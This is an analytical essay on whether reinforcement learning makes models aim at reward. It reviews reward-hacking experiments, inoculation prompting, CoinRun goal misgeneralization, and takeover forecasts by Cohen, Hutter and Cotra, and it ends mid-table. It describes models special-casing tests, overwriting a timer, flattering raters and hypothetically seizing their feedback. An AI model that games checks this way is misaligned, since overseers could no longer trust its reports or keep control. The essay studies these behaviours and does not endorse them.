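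The reinforcement account is compatible with reward producing new behaviour as well as amplifying existing behaviour. An update acts on behaviour that has occurred, but it also changes what the model will try next. Programs that learn a board game by starting from random moves eventually play in ways that random play would practically never produce. Whether that play counts as new or amplified depends partly on how many attempts one would have allowed the original program.

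### Honest answers with suspect reasoning

Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, kept the outcome fixed and varied the reasoning behind it. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with several tests each, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating that test's input as a special case. In an added instruction, the experimenters told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and warned, "Otherwise, you won't be rewarded". With that instruction, the model cheated 28% of the time. The experimenters threw out the cheating answers and kept 146 honest programs, along with the reasoning the model wrote before each one.

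They then trained the model on these examples in two ways. When the instruction stayed in the prompt, the model cheated less afterwards. When they removed the instruction, so that the model learned to give the same reasoning and the same honest program in response to the plain problem, it cheated more on new problems of the same kind. It cheated nearly as often as a model trained on nothing but cheating answers with the instruction left in. (A commenter objects that the different training prompts make this last comparison unfair.)

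Every example the model trained on contained an honest program, but half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. On the incentive account, the model should have learned to write honest programs. On the reinforcement account, training made both the honest programs and the talk about tests more likely, and a model that thinks more about passing the tests may well cheat more.

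But the account didn't predict which effect would be stronger. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini cheated a lot at first. Training them on the same examples without the instruction reduced the cheating, but training with the instruction left in reduced it more.

Strictly speaking, this was supervised training on selected examples, but it is close to reinforcement learning. REINFORCE would do much the same with no baseline and a reward of 1 for the kept answers and 0 for the others. The main difference is that REINFORCE normally uses the same prompt to generate an answer and to train on it.

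Turner, who had suggested that correct labels might not be enough, sees the result as support for the idea that reward reinforces earlier computations. Another commenter points out that the experiment supports this only for the written reasoning, not for the calculations inside the network. Training on the programs alone would help show how much the reasoning mattered, and Azarbal agrees that this would be a valuable test.

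### The same behaviour under a different instruction

Azarbal's group made cheating more common by removing an instruction to cheat. Two papers from October 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, instead add an instruction during training to behave badly, so that bad behaviour is less likely when the instruction is absent.

*Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025) describes models trained on insecure code. Such training can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. When the training prompt described the model as a malicious, evil assistant, the model rarely behaved badly under an ordinary prompt afterwards. It had still learned the bad behaviour, since the prompt "You are evil" easily brought it back and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree.

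*Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025) includes a simpler test, in which training favoured answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompt asked for brevity, the model later answered neutral prompts nearly as playfully as a model trained without the request, but with almost none of the brevity. An instruction's effect during training could be predicted from how strongly it brought out the trait before training.

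This probably works because the gradient is small for actions that are already likely. A model prompted to be brief would probably be brief anyway, so training mostly strengthens the playfulness, which was not in the prompt.

Azarbal describes a related method for reinforcement learning, called recontextualization. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and training then updates the model as if it had written them under a prompt that tolerates misbehaviour. This is meant to make good behaviour more likely even when the prompt allows bad behaviour.

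Inoculation is consistent with the incentive account. A model that wanted reward might learn that insecure code earns reward when the prompt describes it as evil, and then have no reason to write it under an ordinary prompt. The results rule out only the crude view that rewarding the same behaviour always has the same effect on a model.

### A model that did want reward

A model that pursued reward might have given much the same results in most of these experiments, because a lucky coin toss would strengthen that motive just as it would strengthen a habit. So the experiments can't show that the models didn't want reward.

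But training can change a model a great deal without any such desire causing the change. The clearest case is the later version of OLMo2, when it trained for 500 updates on answers that the earlier version had written. The later version wrote no answers of its own during this training, so nothing it wanted could have affected the answers or their rewards. In its best run, it still went from 13.5% to 80.0%.

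The cheating experiment is harder to reconcile with the view that wanting reward never matters. The original instruction made reward depend on passing the tests, and the reasoning in the examples often stated passing them as the aim. Training on these examples made GPT-4o-mini cheat more, even though none of them contained a cheating answer. We can't tell from the rate of cheating alone whether the model became more inclined to aim at passing the tests or picked up a way of reasoning that tends to end in cheating.

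## Systems that receive, predict or plan for reward

In nearly all of these experiments, the model's answers were finished before anyone computed a reward, and the reward affected the model only by changing its parameters. Policy-gradient training normally works this way, but other kinds of reinforcement learning do not. Some programs predict reward whenever they act, or search for the course of action with the highest predicted reward. A few take reward as an input. Ringer's remark that the model never sees the reward is therefore true of only some designs.

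### Predicting reward

REINFORCE and GRPO use reward only in the update. PPO's second network, which predicts the final score, is a critic. A critic predicts the return, the total reward from a given moment to the end of the episode. Methods that train a critic alongside the policy are called actor-critic methods. A situation's value is the average return a policy gets from that situation.

Training corrects the critic by comparing its predictions with the reward, so the critic contains an estimate of reward. The policy, or actor, chooses its actions without using that estimate, and developers can delete the critic after training. Ringer, replying to comments on his post, says that a critic therefore changes nothing from the policy's point of view.

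Another commenter objects that the actor and the critic often share layers. Corrections to the critic then change the actor too, and the actor can use whatever the shared layers compute to predict reward. Ringer's answer does not adequately address such networks. But the actor can use this information without having reward as a goal. For example, a shared layer that detects an unhandled error would help the critic predict a low score and help the actor fix the error, even if the actor's choices did not depend on the score.

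Q-learning has no separate actor. One network predicts the return from each possible action, and the program takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from some random tries during training. After each action, the algorithm moves the prediction Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later reward count for less. If r is 0, the best prediction in the next situation is 10 and γ is 0.9, the target is 9. A prediction of 5 would rise to 7 with a step size of 0.5.

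Reward is not an input to this network either. But the statement "it takes the action that it predicts will earn the most reward" literally describes the calculation, which it would not do for REINFORCE. The program follows its predictions even when they are wrong.

### Searching for the best outcome

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes its neural network, which takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, 1 for a win). To choose a move, the program simulates many continuations of the game. It favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, that led to good positions in earlier simulations, and that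 it has not tried much. During training, it runs 800 simulations per move and tends to play the moves it simulated most.

AlphaZero's reward is the result of the game, which it uses in two ways. After each game, training moves the network's estimates towards the actual result, and its move probabilities towards the proportions that the search produced. During the search, whenever a simulation reaches the end of a game, the program uses the true result under the rules instead of an estimate. AlphaZero therefore uses reward before it acts, but only the reward of simulated games. Early in a game, few simulations reach the end, so the search relies mostly on estimates.

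MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, works without the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained a network to predict the reward for each imagined action, the value of the situation that follows, and the policy. For a simulation three actions deep, the search gives the plan a score of

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³v₃,

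where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the predicted rewards and v₃ is the predicted value at the end. In video games MuZero used a γ of 0.997. With predicted rewards of 0, 10 and 0 and a predicted value of 50, the score is 9.97 + 49.55, or about 59.5.

Ringer thought that MuZero's search does "want" plans that its value function rates highly. A commenter on Ringer's post replied that the system as a whole could fairly be said to want reward if the search also counted predicted rewards, but couldn't remember whether it did. The formula above shows that it does, but every term in the formula is a prediction. Unlike AlphaZero, MuZero uses the network's value even when a simulated game has ended, so no true result ever enters its search.

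### Taking reward as an input

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, turned reinforcement learning into a prediction problem much like the pretraining of a language model. Their network learns from recorded episodes to predict the player's next action from the recent situations and actions, along with the return that the player went on to collect. To use the network, the user enters a desired return. *A Minimalist Prompt for Zero-Shot Policy Learning* (2024) describes how the reward earned is subtracted from this number as the episode proceeds. If the user asks for 90 points and the system earns 10, the next input is 80.

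Ringer agrees that decision transformers "get" reward, but he classes them as generative models rather than systems that want it. This seems right, because nothing in the design favours a high return over a low one. If the network is trained on recordings of good and bad players and the user asks for 20 points, it should imitate a player who scored 20.

Decision transformers also don't work out the value of one situation from the value of the next, as Q-learning does. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls trajectory stitching their central limitation. If one recording has a good opening and another a good ending, the network may fail to join them into an episode better than either. Later versions often use other inputs. *DT-JEPA* (2026) describes some that replace the desired return with future states or add demonstrations of the task, so things other than reward can also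 steer such a network.

Other networks receive their past rewards as inputs. RL², a method from 2016, trains a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and gives it its previous action and reward at each step. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, explains the effect with a choice between two levers, only one of which usually gives a reward. The REINFORCE algorithm trains a simple network with no inputs to pull the left lever. If training then stops and someone swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling the left one forever. A recurrent network that receives its rewards as input and was trained with such swaps pulls the wrong lever a few times and then switches, even though its parameters stay fixed.

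A player should change levers once a swap is more likely than not. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the odds that a swap has just happened are 1 to 99. Each failure multiplies these odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. They are 64 to 99 after three failures and 256 to 99 after four, so the player should switch after the fourth. A network can approximate this calculation or learn a cruder rule, such as "switch after four failures", that produces the same behaviour here.

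Language models can adapt in a similar way when the prompt lists their earlier attempts with scores and asks for a better one. A programming model that runs the tests while it works also reads the results as text. These results may be almost the same as the reward it will get at the end, so it is true only in a narrow sense that such a model never sees the reward.

### An agent that maximizes reward by definition

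The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. At each step, AIXI receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computer program that could have produced everything it has received so far, and gives shorter programs more weight (2^(−ℓ) for a program of ℓ bits). It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward up to some future time, assuming it will choose its later actions the same way.

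Reward is both AIXI's input and, by definition, its goal. Turner accepts this and expects that AIXI would take control of its own reward unless the reward were something like a constant. But nobody can build AIXI, because its calculation covers infinitely many programs and no computer could complete it. Turner also doubts that real training produces anything close to AIXI.

Changing the scoring while keeping a system's parameters fixed is a useful way to compare all these designs. If a draw in chess began to count as a win, AlphaZero would start steering towards draws that its search could reach, even though its network would still output a value of 0 for them.

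| Design | Where reward enters | Effect on behaviour if the scoring changes after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy gradient | The update | None |
| Actor-critic | The update and the critic's training | None |
| Q-learning | Training of the predictions that decide each action | None |
| AlphaZero | Training, and the results of simulated games that finish | Some, where the search reaches the end of the game |
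| MuZero | Training of the predictions that the search adds up | None |
| Decision transformer | Training, and an input giving the return still to be earned | The input changes, but does not show which actions now pay |
| Network given past rewards | The update and the input | It may adapt, if training prepared it for such changes |
| AIXI | The input and the definition of the best action | It learns the new scoring from the rewards it receives |

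### What convergence theorems guarantee

The belief that training produces reward maximizers draws some support from theorems showing that certain algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest return. Value iteration is the simplest of these algorithms. It keeps a table with one value for each situation and repeatedly replaces every value by

V(s) ← max over actions of [r + γV(s′)].

In a simple example, an agent moves between four rooms in a row. Exiting left from room 1 ends the episode with a reward of 1, and exiting right from room 4 ends it with a reward of 10. All other moves earn nothing, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

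| Pass through the table | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

Each pass spreads the value of the large reward back one room. Until the fourth pass, the best move from room 1 seems to be left, for the reward of 1. After it, the best move is right, and further passes change nothing. The theorem guarantees that this works for any finite table with γ below 1, because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. These theorems matter to Turner's argument because, if one of the rooms had a switch that set the score to 1,000, the final policy would press it.

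Value iteration needs a complete list of situations, moves and rewards. Q-learning works from experience instead. It has a similar guarantee if it stores a separate number for every action in every situation, keeps trying each of those actions indefinitely, and shrinks its step sizes at a suitable rate. A Q-learner that always starts in room 1 and always leaves to the left will correctly predict a reward of 1 for doing so, but it will never encounter the reward of 10.

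Large systems cannot explore enough to meet this condition. Turner points out that a language model in training won't try every possible answer even once. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens.

Neural networks add a further problem, because correcting the prediction for one situation also changes the predictions for others. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, by Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, traces one such problem to updates that assume combinations of choices that no single setting of the parameters can express. The predictions can then be too high or too low, or never settle. *Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms* (2024) adds that steady improvement is not enough to reach the best policy, since the steps can become ever smaller. A policy that gained 1/4 of a point, then 1/8, then 1/16 and so on would improve forever without gaining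 more than half a point in total.

So Turner is right that no theorem guarantees that a large trained system will maximize reward, but that is weak evidence that it won't. AlphaZero, for example, trained on 44 million games of chess, a tiny fraction of the possible games, and then played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, without losing one.

The theorems also describe only a policy's behavior, not the mechanism that produces it. For chess endings with only a few pieces, programs can look up perfect play in a precomputed table. A policy that followed a table listing only the best move for each position would get the highest possible reward without containing any representation of reward.

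### Gwern's objection

Gwern argues, in long exchanges with Turner, that reward is the optimization target of many reinforcement learning systems, and that Turner's thesis holds only if systems that plan are treated as annoying exceptions. Gwern considers this a serious omission because he expects highly capable systems to plan. He sees AlphaZero's network as merely a cache of results that the search would otherwise have to work out again. With enough search, the true results of finished games would replace the network's estimates and correct any errors in them.

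He also points out that game programs of this kind give up pieces or territory when they are ahead, because their reward depends on whether they win, not by how much. This is good evidence that they don't pursue captured pieces. It is weaker evidence about the search, since AlphaZero's network also learns from wins and losses and could have learned to favor safe wins on its own.

Turner's main reply is the note he added to *Reward is not the optimization target* in September 2023, which restricts the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. In the exchanges, he agrees that a search over actual rewards optimizes reward, and regrets not stating the restriction at the start. But he does not concede that AlphaZero is an example, because he says its search mostly relies on a learned estimate, which may track something that was merely correlated with winning in the past. He cares about how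 much of the system's success comes from searching directly for reward. Ringer makes much the same point about MuZero.

A chess position often has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 900 possible positions after one move by each player, more than the 800 simulations AlphaZero ran per move in training. In its matches it examined 80,000 positions a second for a minute per move, or nearly 5 million, which is still far short of a complete search. Except near the end of a game, then, AlphaZero can't search far enough for true results to correct every error. Even unlimited search wouldn't correct MuZero's errors, because it would find the best plan according to the network's predictions, including the mistaken ones.

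The contribution of search also varies between games. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that longer searches kept improving MuZero's play at Go, but in video games the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. In those games MuZero played well even when it chose actions using only the policy network.

Even so, Turner and Ringer overstate the difference between reward and a learned estimate of it. Any planner, including AIXI, has to rely on predictions. Someone who drives to a shop for milk, wrongly expecting it to be open, is still trying to buy milk. The difference matters when the estimate is consistently wrong. If MuZero's network overrated positions in which it had captured the queen, its search would favor capturing the queen too much, and we could predict its moves better by assuming that it pursues its estimate than by assuming that it pursues reward. For a well-trained network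 in familiar positions, the two assumptions lead to almost the same predictions.

AlphaZero is also a poor test of whether a system is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, meaning one that would take reward without completing the task. In chess, the task is to win, and the reward is given for winning. The search considers only legal moves, none of which changes how the game is scored. Even a planner that pursues reward very effectively can't plan to get it without doing the task, unless its model of the world includes the scoring process.

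Gwern also argues that the recurrent network that switches levers can be trained with REINFORCE. This is a model-free policy-gradient method, the kind Turner's essay covers, so the scope note doesn't address the argument. The training algorithm does no planning, but the network it produces may track reward and choose actions accordingly. Gwern compares this with the way evolution produced people who can plan, even though evolution itself cannot.

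This argument shows that a system's goals can't be inferred from the name of its training algorithm. It doesn't show that policy-gradient training usually produces networks that plan for reward. Gwern notes that a simple rule for switching levers could replace the network's more elaborate calculation, and a network that had learned only the rule would react to reward without planning for it. His objection therefore refutes "reward is not the optimization target" as a general claim about reinforcement learning, but it doesn't settle what a language model trained by policy gradient has learned to pursue.

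## What each account predicts about learned goals

A network trained by policy gradient may have learned to pursue reward, to pursue something that accompanied reward during training, or to follow habits without pursuing any goal. These possibilities look alike until something that always accompanied reward stops doing so. The incentive account and the reinforcement account then predict different behaviour.

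### The coin on the right

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the episode and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports training a network with PPO to play CoinRun from the pixels on the screen. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

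After 200 million steps, the agent was good at reaching the coin. The experimenters then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but seems to use them for the wrong goal.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that only ran and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, since the coin is often in its path. The researchers attribute the difference to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters, and they show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

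However, the coin may have attracted the agents somewhat. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it, and their agents missed it less often than that.

The reinforcement account explains the result without a change in what the model wanted. Reward strengthened running towards the coin and running to the right equally, because in training they were the same behaviour. In *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Ringer says he first thought the model wanted the coin during training and then wanted to go right once the coin had moved. That explanation requires a change of desire with no cause, because nothing in the network had changed between training and testing.

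A defender of the incentive account could say that the agent still wants reward and wrongly believes that it lies at the right-hand end. The agent would be unable to correct this mistake, because its parameters are fixed and the network has no memory. Another of Langosco's tests is relevant to this defence. The PPO critic predicted the most reward just beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When the experimenters made the wall passable, an agent that acted on the critic's prediction would have stopped there. Instead, the agent went through and kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

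So the policy was not following the network's own prediction of reward, even though the policy and the critic share most of their layers. "It runs right" already explains everything that separate beliefs about reward would explain, though the policy could still have such beliefs without the critic revealing them.

This is good evidence about CoinRun and much weaker evidence about language models. The CoinRun network learned from pixels alone, with no text about scores or training, so it had little chance to learn a concept of reward.

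### Two features and one reward

A small calculation shows how the same rewards can produce either goal. In it, a single unit, like the one that determined whether to sort a list, selects between going right and going left. Its inputs are a coin feature, which is 1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and an "always right" feature, which is 2 in every level.

In training the coin is always on the right, so going right is always the rewarded action. Each update changes a weight in proportion to its input, so the second weight grows twice as fast as the first. If the first weight is g, the second is 2g, and the score for going right in training is 1 × g + 2 × 2g = 5g. When the coin is on the left, the first input is −1 and the score is −g + 4g = 3g. This is positive, so the unit is still more likely to go right, away from the coin. If g is 1, it goes right with probability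 0.99 in training and 0.95 when the coin is on the left.

| Size of the coin feature | Size of the "always right" feature | Score for going right in training | Score for going right with the coin on the left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 5g | 3g |
| 1 | 1 | 2g | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 5g | −3g |

The units in the first and last rows behave identically and earn the same rewards throughout training, but later one runs away from the coin and the other runs towards it. This difference comes entirely from the sizes of the features, which represent here how easily a network learns one pattern rather than another.

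The calculation also suggests why Langosco and colleagues' agents went for the coin far more reliably when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Suppose that once g has reached 2 in the first row, one level in 50 has the coin on the left. Without a baseline, the average update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the rewarded action. The value of p(1 − p) is about 0.000045 in an ordinary level, where the unit has almost nothing left to learn, and about 0.0025 in a changed level, 54 times as much. Ordinary levels outnumber changed ones by only 49 to 1, so the changed levels have the greater total effect. They lower the weight on "always right", while both kinds of level raise the weight on the coin.

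The coin's position doesn't have to vary much during training for the agent to learn to find coins elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that replicated the experiment, describes an agent that trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level and then found coins throughout the level.

Other games gave similar results. In one of Langosco's mazes, the agent earned reward for reaching a yellow line. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in the rewards had favoured colour over shape. In another game, only opening chests earned reward, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. In tests where keys were plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest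 of the episode trying to collect the keys displayed in its inventory.

The reinforcement account predicts only that a network will learn something that went along with reward. It did not predict that networks would learn colour over shape, or keys over chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that networks will tend to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or that appear more often, as keys did. Information from outside the rewards can also determine which goal a network learns. Armstrong and colleagues were promoting a company's proprietary algorithm, which worked out two candidate goals for CoinRun and showed a person a picture of each. After the person chose the coin, further training raised the agent's success rate from 59.13% to 71.70%.

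"Goal" may be too strong a word for some of this behaviour. Langosco and colleagues propose a test that compares how probable a behaviour is if the agent is pursuing a goal with how probable it is if the agent is following a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it. They tried the test on artificial paths through a grid. It assigned a probability of 0.9999 to paths towards a target's old location being goal-directed, and 0.07 to mostly random wandering being goal-directed. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in complicated environments, so nobody has shown in this way that the CoinRun agent was pursuing the right-hand end.

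### Does selecting for reward produce a desire for it?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner disputes the common argument that training will produce systems that want reward because it selects for systems that get a lot of it. He objects that the same reasoning would also lead to false conclusions. Like Mikulik, he points to evolution, which selected for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how well an organism passes on its genes, directly and through relatives) without producing organisms that aim at fitness.

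One counterexample is enough to show that "selected for X" does not imply "aims at X", but it is weaker evidence about how often the two go together. Until very recently, no organism had any concept of genetic fitness, so there was no desire for fitness that evolution could strengthen. A language model has already been trained on text about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so the comparison with evolution provides little evidence about its goals.

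Turner also gives a more direct reply. Suppose an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a certain place, which is marked by the only red object around. Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching the place and for reaching red objects, so an agent that wants reward has no advantage over one that likes red things. CoinRun is a real example of this.

The reply works only if reward always coincides with the things that usually accompany it, and graders make mistakes. Suppose that in 5 of 100 programming problems, the tests wrongly reject the correct program but accept one with a special case written in. A model that always writes correct programs passes 95 problems, while a model that writes whatever passes the tests passes all 100. On those 5 problems, training reinforces only the second model's behaviour. Errors in the grader therefore favour models that do what the grader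 accepts over models that do what the developers intended. But a model that aims to pass the tests and a model that aims for a high recorded score would both get 100, so this doesn't show that training favours a desire for reward itself.

Turner asks why anyone would single out thoughts about reward. A robot that puts trash away in a blue room could in principle learn to do so because this leads to blue walls, and nobody worries about that. The comparison is not quite fair, because every task has a reward and few have blue walls. Turner partly concedes this elsewhere in the essay. If a network trains on many kinds of task, such as mazes and sonnets, every task might reinforce thinking about reward, while only mazes would reinforce thinking about mazes. He answers that training selects equally hard for doing each of the tasks. That is true, but a network might still learn one general motive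 more easily than many particular ones.

### The button the robot leaves alone

Turner goes further and argues that a capable agent would choose not to give itself reward. In his example, a person trains a robot to put trash in a can by pressing a button that reinforces whatever the robot has just done. Eventually the robot understands what the button does and could press it itself. It foresees that pressing the button would reinforce pressing it, so it would later press the button more and put away less trash. The robot judges that future by its current goals, which are about trash, so it doesn't press the button.

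Turner thinks this reasoning applies to most aims an agent might have. He also thinks it explains why people don't usually try to stimulate their brain's reward system directly (wireheading).

The argument is sound for a robot that already cares about trash and not about reward. A robot that cared about reward could foresee the same consequences and would press the button. Whether a robot would press the button therefore depends on which aims form first. Turner argued in 2022 that aims related to the task would form first, but he has since given up one of his arguments for this in the case of language models.

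A young robot might also press the button by accident, before it can foresee the consequences, and that would reinforce pressing. Turner suggests keeping the button away from the robot until it understands what pressing would do. This is sensible advice for trainers, but it implies that learning alone could produce a robot that presses the button.

Two of the essay's footnotes make its conclusion even less comforting. In one, Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope says the robot would probably want to control the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its aims. Pope counts this as seeking power rather than reward, but the distinction may not matter to the person who loses the button. In the other, Turner guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure were the brain's reward, that choice would make them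 reward optimizers by his definition. He says he doesn't know how pleasure and reward are related in the brain, but he doubts they are the same thing.

### Forecasts of disaster

Some well-known forecasts of disaster give reward a central place. One of them, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), considers an idealized agent that learns what its goal is from what it observes. If people send the agent a large reward because they are pleased with the world, it may conclude that they were pleased by sending the reward, and no observation could prove it wrong.

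Cohen and Hutter give an example in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a summary for general readers in The Conversation. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera shows the number to an agent, which chooses its actions to maximize it. In the agent's experience, the reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number in the camera's view. To find out which one determines the reward, the agent puts a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera, and the reward matches the number on the paper. The agent then works to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever. It can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids or people, so if it is powerful enough, it leaves no energy for anyone else.

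Like the coin and the right-hand end of the level, the box and the camera always agreed in the past. But the imagined agent notices the ambiguity and does an experiment to resolve it, whereas the CoinRun agent just ran right. Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent chooses its actions to maximize reward, and argue about what such an agent would take reward to be. Their conclusion may well hold for planners like AIXI, and for any trained network that came to plan for reward, but they give no reason to expect policy-gradient training to produce such a network.

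Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) argues that training would lead to the pursuit of reward. Cotra imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on many kinds of tasks, largely with human ratings. She assumes that companies race to build more powerful models, that this method produces extremely capable ones, and that the company takes only obvious safety measures. Alex comes to understand that it is being trained and how its raters think. The raters have biases, so an honest answer sometimes scores lower than a pleasing one. For example, a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s would have scored better by not saying that the Earth goes round the Sun. Cotra concludes that Alex would "play the training game", behaving in whatever way looks best to the people who score it.

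Cotra says that Alex is "incentivized" to deceive, but she explains in a footnote that she means only that deception would earn more reward than the alternatives. The word does not imply that Alex wants reward as a dog wants a biscuit. She treats whether training would find deception as a separate question. She thinks it would, arguing that training powerful enough to produce Alex is unlikely to miss deception just because that would suit us best.

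The reinforcement account supports part of this argument. If Alex sometimes flatters its raters and this scores above average, flattery will become more common. But that gives Alex a tendency to flatter in familiar situations, while Cotra's argument requires a general aim of scoring well that Alex can apply in situations that never came up in training. She calls this a natural way for the training to generalize. CoinRun shows that a network can generalize differently, although a model that understands its own training has more ways to generalize than a network that receives only pixels.

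Cotra's forecast doesn't depend entirely on Alex wanting reward. If Alex still pursues reward after its release, she expects it to take control of whatever determines the reward. If it has picked up other aims, as humans picked up desires for companionship and prestige, she expects it to take control anyway, because people could otherwise keep changing it. She uses the comparison with evolution for nearly the opposite purpose to Turner's. Showing that Alex doesn't want reward would remove only one of her two routes to disaster. The other route requires aims ambitious enough to make a takeover worthwhile, and a goal the developers didn't intend may not be that ambitious, as with the CoinRun agent, which had a mistaken goal but no use for power.

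Turner accuses Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities", also from 2022, of treating the pursuit of reward as part of the definition of reinforcement learning. That charge seems too simple, because Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue that training on an exact objective doesn't put that objective inside the system. He argues separately that a system would be deadly even if it did learn to want a high reward signal, because the signal doesn't reliably measure what people want.

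In a comment under *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner recalls a talk in which Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, said that reinforcement learning trains reward maximizers and cited Cohen's work. Another commenter suggests that Bengio may only have meant that training searches for a policy with high reward, which is true. Turner is fairly sure that Bengio was talking about what trained policies do in new situations, but adds that Bengio later seemed to back down. This is thin evidence of Bengio's view, because it rests on the memory of someone who disagrees with him.

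### Deception without a desire for reward

If some of these forecasts don't depend on the model wanting reward, it should be possible to state the danger without assuming that it does. Ringer tries this in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*. He starts with the argument that a model trained on human approval will fool people because it wants their approval, and replaces it with two separate arguments.

In the first case, raters sometimes approve answers they would have rejected if they had known more, and training makes such answers more common. This only requires raters to make mistakes in a consistent direction.

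The second concerns a model whose internal goal closely tracks the raters' scores. Ringer allows that such a model really could "want" to score well. Deceiving the raters is one way for it to reach that goal.

Under the first argument, a model should mislead people mainly in ways that resemble the ones that earned approval, while under the second it could invent a new deception the first time one was useful. The second argument also needs an extra premise about how the model came to have such a goal. For this reason Ringer changed his mind about Cotra's forecast. He used to think a model was certain to play the training game, and now thinks it could, but only after training has somehow made it pursue goals.

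Only some claims about reward can be restated without attributing a desire to the model. For example, "the model flatters people to get reward" can become "training made flattery more common because people rated it highly". The same can't be done with "the model will seize the company's computers to get reward", because the model never seized computers in training. Anyone making that forecast has to explain how the model would have acquired a general aim.

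### Cheating without a desire for reward

A model that doesn't want reward can still cheat. If hard-coding the answers passes the tests, training makes hard-coding more likely, whatever the model's goal was. After seeing language models cheat on their tests, readers of Turner's argument that reward is not the target often asked him whether he had been wrong.

Turner replied in December 2025 by separating two kinds of reward hacking. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as hard-coding. In reward optimization, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake. For example, it might overwrite the reward function to always return the largest possible number, or search for whatever input a reward model scores highest. A 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues had called both reward hacking. Turner says that almost all observed cases are specification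 gaming, whereas his 2022 essay was about reward optimization.

Turner is right that a cheating model doesn't refute the essay. But his distinction conflates what a model interferes with and why it does so. A model that wanted reward but had no access to the stored score might also hard-code answers, because that would be its best way to get reward. Turner acknowledges that different motives can produce the same behaviour and that nobody can yet test reliably for the motive. If so, his claim that the observed cases are almost purely specification gaming goes beyond the evidence, because the cases are also consistent with a model that wants reward.

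Commenters also question where to draw the line between reward tampering and specification gaming. One describes a model that was told to minimize a function's running time and overwrote the timer to return 0, which looks like tampering with the reward. Another would count the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, and therefore the case as specification gaming, but accepts that some cases will be borderline. Olli Järviniemi, who wrote a favourable review of *Reward is not the optimization target*, counts the test-cheating of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, as a real example of reward-seeking. Turner discusses the same model's corner-cutting as specification gaming.

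A further comment suggests a middle position, in which models such as OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task", but what counts as the task is closer to what earns reward than to what the user meant. Tampering with test code might then count as solving it, while tampering with the reward itself would not. On this view, a programming model could have learned at least three different things:

| What the model learned to aim at | If a test rejects the correct program | If it believes nobody will run the tests | If it can edit the recorded score |
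| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct programs | Writes the correct program and fails | Writes the correct program | Leaves the score alone |
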